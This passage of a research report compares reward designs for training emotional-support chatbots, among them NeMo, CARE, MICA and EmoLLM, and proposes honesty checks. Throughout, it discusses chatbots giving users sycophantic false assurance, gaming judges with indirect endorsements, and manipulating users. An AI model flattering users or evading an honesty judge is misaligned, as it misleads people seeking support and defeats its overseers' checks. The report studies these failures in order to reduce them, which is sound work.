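A challenge may upset the user before it helps, so NeMo evaluates a reply by more than the user's immediate reaction. It restores the simulated user to the moment before the reply, continues the conversation for a set number of turns, and measures how much the user's emotional and cognitive scores have changed.

The number of turns matters. Take the two invented conversations used earlier to compare reward schemes, in which the chatbot either agrees throughout or challenges the user at the second reply. Looking ahead from that reply gives these changes in the emotion score:

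| Turns ahead | Agreement | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −15 |
| 2 | +10 | +5 |
| 3 | +15 | +25 |

The researchers tried all three settings and got the best results with two turns. They think a longer look-ahead mixes in too many effects of later replies. In this example, though, looking ahead two turns would still favour agreement if only emotion were scored, so the challenge would have to make up the difference by improving the user's understanding.

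### How NeMo combines the two scores

NeMo combines two scores into a single reward. When a reply improves one score and harms the other, it gives each a weight of one half; otherwise, it uses the character's current weights. The researchers say this prevents an improvement in one score from compensating for harm to the other.

The rule reduces that compensation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for cognition, as they are at the start of the published conversation, and a soothing reply raises the emotional score by 10 while lowering the cognitive score by 5. The plain weighted sum is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Under NeMo's rule, the reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so a reply that harmed the user's understanding still earns a positive reward.

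The table adds a challenge with the opposite effects, and repeats the calculation with the weights from the end of the published conversation:

| Weights (emotion, cognition) | Reply | Emotional change | Cognitive change | Plain weighted sum | NeMo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | Soothing, harms understanding | +10 | −5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | Upsetting, helps understanding | −5 | +10 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
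| 0.24, 0.76 | Soothing, harms understanding | +10 | −5 | −1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.24, 0.76 | Upsetting, helps understanding | −5 | +10 | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Early in the conversation, NeMo's rule helps honest challenge, because it turns a negative reward into a positive one and removes the soothing reply's advantage. Later, when the user is ready for guidance, the rule hurts honest challenge, because it gives the two replies equal rewards when the plain sum would strongly favour the challenge.

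NeMo uses GRPO, which compares each reply with others from the same point in the conversation, so training may not reinforce a reply even if its reward is positive. A reply that raises both scores by 5 gets a reward of 5 at either stage, which is higher than the rewards of both replies in the table. "No wonder you're upset" followed by a useful question could be such a reply, but the policy has to generate it often enough for training to reinforce it.

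NeMo's rule also worked better than the alternatives in the researchers' tests, with a cognitive score of 69.31, compared with 65.12 for equal weights throughout and 64.71 for the character's weights throughout. Rewarding understanding alone did worse overall than either equal weights or rewarding emotion alone, so a developer can't fix a mood reward by simply replacing it with a cognitive one.

### What NeMo achieved

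NeMo starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as RLVER. These are the main results with MindFlow's test users:

| Model | Cognitive score | Emotional score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 56.69 | 61.12 |
| RLVER | 59.81 | 73.95 |
| NeMo after imitation only | 64.42 | 82.55 |
| NeMo after reinforcement learning | 69.31 | 88.86 |

RLVER raised the emotional score by about 13 points and the cognitive score by only 3, as one would expect from a reward for mood alone. NeMo improved both scores, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results.

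The new reward clearly helped, but most of NeMo's improvement over the original model came before the reinforcement learning. In a warm-up stage, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had access to the simulated user's hidden needs, rewrote the model's replies, and the model learned to imitate the rewrites that met those needs. This stage accounts for about 60% of the cognitive gain and more than three quarters of the emotional gain.

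NeMo's lead over RLVER in cognitive score also shrank from 9.5 points to about 5 when the researchers raised the conversation limit from 10 turns to 15. NeMo's score rose to 74.43 and RLVER's to 69.25. RLVER may therefore do some of the same work but take more turns to do it.

The team repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, and NeMo again came first. But NeMo's three scores in this test are identical to the ones the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-4o as a chatbot. At least one set is probably a copying error, so this result isn't much evidence that NeMo would still lead with a different simulator. Better evidence comes from tests with two simulated users designed by other teams, where NeMo's cognitive scores were about 4 and 10 points higher than RLVER's.

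Four college students compared complete conversations by NeMo and RLVER without knowing which was which. They preferred NeMo on most measures, especially attentiveness, depth of connection and overall quality. But the users in these conversations were simulated, and nobody asked the students whether the chatbots' claims were justified.

The researchers also tested the models on PsyDial, a collection of real mental-health support conversations. Each model wrote replies to existing conversations, and the replies were scored from 1 to 5. NeMo scored 3.11 overall, RLVER 2.96 and the original model 2.34. Guidance was among NeMo's clearest leads over RLVER (3.00 against 2.65). Student annotators also preferred NeMo's replies. But the people in those conversations never saw these replies, so the test can't show whether NeMo would have helped them.

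### Does a better cognitive score mean a truer view?

MindFlow's cognitive score is supposed to reward a chatbot for changing a mistaken view, but the simulator can't independently check whether a view is mistaken. Neither the prompt that updates the character's view nor the one that scores the change contains a separate record of what happened. The update prompt contains the previous view, the chatbot's latest reply and a limit on how far the view may change. The scoring prompt contains the character's views and emotions before and after the reply, plus the character's best level of arousal.

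Suppose the chatbot says of the birthday quarrel, "Your friend was selfish. Wait for her to apologise." The user has a clear explanation and a definite plan, so the cognitive score could rise. The friend's twelve-hour shift can't affect the score unless the user already knows about it or the chatbot brings it up. The scoring model might still give a lower score to such a one-sided explanation, but the reward doesn't require it to.

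A related problem may be that the user's cognitive score doesn't clearly separate good challenges from never questioning the user. The researchers found that this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings of the chatbot as non-judgmental, but only 0.39 with ratings of its guidance. A chatbot can challenge the user without judging them, for example by asking how the friend took the remark, but never questioning them is an easier way to seem non-judgmental.

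### CARE: a new scoring guide at every turn

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues took a different approach with CARE, which replaces the simulated user's emotion score with a scoring guide that a language model writes anew at each turn. The guide covers understanding the user's situation, validating their feelings and strengthening their ability to act. It gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and lists specific criteria that another model scores.

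The definition of understanding leaves room for honest challenge, because it includes clarifying or reframing how the user sees the situation. In one published case, the guide gives validation a weight of 0.45, understanding 0.30 and the ability to act 0.25. Suppose a guide for the birthday quarrel used the same weights, and the two replies got these invented scores out of 5:

| Reply | Validation | Understanding | Ability to act | Weighted total |
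|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You did nothing wrong." | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.10 |
| "No wonder you're upset. Did she say anything before she left?" | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

The question scores higher overall even though validation has the largest weight, but this result depends on the criteria. If the guide for that turn included relieving the user's self-blame as a goal, "You did nothing wrong" could score well for understanding as well as validation. The model that writes the guide is given only the conversation so far, so it has no more information about the quarrel than the chatbot does.

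Huang and colleagues trained this model in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 guides based on existing support conversations, including some from ESConv. It then learned from 2,800 pairs of replies. Three annotators judged each pair, and the model earned more reward when its guide gave the majority's choice a higher score than the rejected reply.

Human preferences are a useful check on a simulator, but they can bring back the bias towards agreement. Huang and colleagues' annotators judged replies to other people's problems, and the researchers don't mention giving them any outside facts to check the user's account against. In both published examples, the preferred and rejected replies all agree with the user. One preferred reply begins with "Exactly", and the other with "Your judgment is right". Agreement may have been appropriate in both conversations, but pairs in which both replies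 agree can't train the model to prefer a good challenge.

Learning from the preferences also changed the weights. Before this stage, understanding had the largest weight throughout the conversation. Afterwards, validation had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, and it got more weight when the user's emotions were negative. CARE's training conversations lasted eight turns, so if both counts define a turn the same way, understanding rarely had the largest weight during the chatbot's training.

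### CARE's results

Huang and colleagues applied the new reward to both RLVER's training method and MICA's. The RLVER version usually did slightly better. Here it is compared with MICA, the strongest earlier system overall, under three judges:

| Judge | SAGE, MICA | SAGE, CARE | EQ-Bench 3, MICA | EQ-Bench 3, CARE | EMPA, MICA | EMPA, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | 91.4 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
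| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 | 96.5 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

CARE leads in every comparison, but its lead varies a lot. On EMPA, it leads by 55 points with Gemini as the judge and by 13 with GPT-5.5. EMPA measures nearly the same three kinds of empathy that CARE rewards, which probably raises CARE's score.

CARE's near-perfect SAGE scores could partly reflect false assurance. About one in eight of SAGE's users secretly wants to hear that they were not at fault. Even if all the others finished at 100, these users would have to average about 90 for the overall average to reach 98.9. CARE must therefore leave nearly all of them satisfied, whether or not they were to blame. It may do so through excellent validation alone, but the score can't distinguish that from false assurance.

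Some of the other results are more encouraging. Under all three judges, CARE scored higher than MICA for psychological insight on EQ-Bench 3 and lower for warmth, so its advantage didn't come just from sounding kinder. Compared with RLVER, it used less paraphrasing and advice and more reappraisal, which means offering a new way to see the situation. Reappraisal can be comforting as well as unwelcome, though. In one published case, the chatbot challenges a parent's belief that their son's withdrawal proves they have failed, which is a challenge most parents would be glad to hear.

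In separate tests, writing new criteria each turn mattered more than adjusting the weights. On SAGE, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the score fell from 91.4 to 64.2 with equal weights and to 41.6 with fixed criteria. The guides are still far from reliable at matching human preferences. On 166 new pairs of replies, the one people had chosen scored higher 59% of the time and the rejected one scored higher 29% of the time, with the rest tied.

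Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive. They recommend monitoring for manipulation, over-reliance and advice beyond the system's competence. The warning is justified because a chatbot that can detect when someone is ready to reconsider a quarrel could also strengthen a false belief at that moment.

### MICA and value reinforcement

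MICA, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, mainly changes which replies get the credit. It uses EMPA's simulated users. Three coordinates represent each user's unmet needs for understanding, emotional validation and encouragement to act, and all three needs are met at the origin. A reply's immediate reward is how much closer it moves the user to that point. If the needs start at (3, 4, 0), the distance to the origin is 5. A reply that changes them to (3, 1, 0) reduces the distance to about 3.16 and gets a reward of 1.84.

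MICA also gives each reply credit for the rewards that come after it, reduced by 5% per turn. A challenge that earns −1 and is followed by rewards of 3 on the next two turns has a return of −1 + 2.85 + 2.71, or about 4.6. MICA normalizes the immediate reward and this return separately, then gives them equal weight. A useful question can therefore get credit even if it first makes the conversation harder, and a careless remark gets less credit from an otherwise good conversation.

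MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on EMPA from 15.7 to 58.2, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 28.2. This is a large improvement in learning what users need, but none of the three coordinates measures accuracy. A false assurance could therefore still reduce the distance if it made the user feel understood.

*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* uses a reward that depends even less on mood. At each turn, one model chooses which values to encourage, such as benevolence or self-direction. The chatbot's reward is the number of times the seeker expresses those values in their next three messages.

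The paper gives a good reason to change the reward. An emotion classifier scored a perfunctory "Thank you" at 0.758 for positivity, but a message in which the seeker committed to change and admitted it wouldn't be easy at only 0.583. A value reward can take that commitment into account.

The value reward did only slightly better than the emotion reward. Estimated distress after the conversation was 1.75 out of 5 with the value reward and 1.86 with the emotion reward, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The two systems almost tied in direct comparisons of how well they reinforced values. Two clinical psychologists, both co-authors, praised the value-trained chatbot for validating people's difficulties and pointing out their strengths, but wanted it to understand their circumstances better. The researchers haven't tested the chatbot's long-term effects.

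The user's values don't show who was right in the birthday quarrel, either. A user acting on benevolence might ring the friend, while one acting on self-direction might end the friendship. The reward would count either choice as a success if it expressed the chosen value, even if the user based it on a false account of the evening.

### Training with a known truth

One attempted remedy is to leave out the simulated users who want validation. In experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, this kept RLVER-style training from making the Qwen model noticeably more willing to endorse posters who were at fault, but it did not reward the model for becoming more honest. Real users will also continue to want validation.

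A more direct remedy would be to train on scenarios in which the designers know what happened. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used known verdicts to test models, and using them in the reward is a natural next step. In the design proposed here, the simulator would write a full account of the quarrel, including the friend's side, but give the simulated user only a partial or mistaken version. A separate judge with the full account would penalize the chatbot for false assurances.

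The penalty would need to be large enough to outweigh the better mood. Suppose taking the user's side leads to a final mood reward of 0.80, while validating the feeling and asking a question leads to 0.70. If a fraction q of users were at fault, honesty would pay only if the penalty for each false assurance were greater than:

(0.80 − 0.70) / q

The penalty would have to exceed 0.40 if a quarter of users were at fault, and 1.0 if one in ten were, which is more than the largest possible mood reward. A small honesty penalty could therefore seem adequate but have little effect in training.

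The judge should also penalize false blame. Otherwise, the chatbot could avoid every false assurance by telling all users that they were partly at fault, which would be terrible for someone describing abuse. For the same reason, researchers should check whether training makes the model better at distinguishing users who were partly at fault from those who weren't, not just whether it endorses fewer people.

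The chatbot can't know facts that nobody has told it, so the reward shouldn't require it to guess who was at fault. The chatbot should be able to earn a good score by leaving blame open or by asking a question that brings out the missing fact. Many quarrels also have no single guilty party, so it would often be better to check specific facts, such as whether the friend had come straight from work, than to ask a judge to assign blame.

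MindFlow would be a good place to try this because it already keeps a written record of the user's view. Its designers could add the full account to the scoring prompt and raise the cognitive score only when the user's view moves closer to that account. A reply such as "Your friend was selfish" would then lose points even if it gave the user a clear explanation and plan. The designers would also need to change the rule for combining scores, or a large enough emotional gain could still outweigh the loss.

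### A separate score for honesty

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that includes something close to an honesty score. Before replying, the chatbot reasons about the facts of the situation, the user's needs and how the user interprets events. A judge then rates what the researchers call "cognitive reliability", the quality of that reasoning and the plausibility of the chatbot's predictions about how the user will react. The total reward also includes a score for how the user's emotions are predicted to change.

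In tests based on everyday emotional conversations, EmoLLM scored 4.86 for the user's emotional state, compared with 4.74 for RLVER and 4.58 for the original Qwen3-8B model. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that EmoLLM remained factually reliable. These promising results suggest that a reward can include reliability without giving up emotional benefit. But EmoLLM takes its facts from the conversation, so its information about a quarrel is limited to what the user chooses to share. Its training also covers technical and medical questions, for which reliable outside information is much easier to find.

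Another proposal is a narrower honesty score that checks only whether the chatbot has grounds for what it says, which could avoid the need for outside facts. The chatbot would lose points for saying "Your friend was selfish" because it has heard only one side, and for praising an idea it has never seen. It would lose none for saying "It was your birthday, and you ended up alone." This score would work for real conversations as well as simulated ones.

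Language models can probably do part of this job already, since the judges that Zhang, Xie and colleagues used were good at telling endorsement from warmth. Training against such a judge would be harder than using it for a test, because training would favor endorsements that the judge misses. For example, "Some people don't know how to treat a friend like you" makes no direct claim about fault, but the user will understand that it blames the other person. Researchers would need a different judge, preferably a human one, to check the finished model. The weight that the reward gives to honesty also matters. OpenAI's early explanation of the GPT-4o failure was that new rewards had weakened a signal that was limiting sycophancy.

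### Rewarding what happens later

NeMo and MICA reward later effects, but only within the same simulated conversation. A developer could instead ask real users a week later whether the advice still seemed right, whether they had spoken to the other person and how the relationship was going. Trials such as those by Ibrahim and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues have measured outcomes after two or three weeks, but to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. Using such outcomes as a reward is therefore also this report's proposal.

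Asking users about their mood later, after the chat has ended, would increase the reward for an honest challenge whose benefit appears only after the user logs off. A user who leaves angry but apologises the next morning would then count as a success. But later answers could still reward a chatbot for encouraging false beliefs. Someone who ended a friendship because a chatbot called the friend selfish may feel fine about it a week later, particularly if they never learn that the friend had been working a twelve-hour shift. Asking the friend as well would help, but few friends would agree to take part.

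The main practical problem is that the differences may be small. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks was about a fifth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 400 people per group. Recruiting that many is manageable when comparing two finished chatbots, but reinforcement learning has to compare thousands of individual replies. For now, later outcomes would be more useful for deciding which trained model to release than for rewarding each reply.
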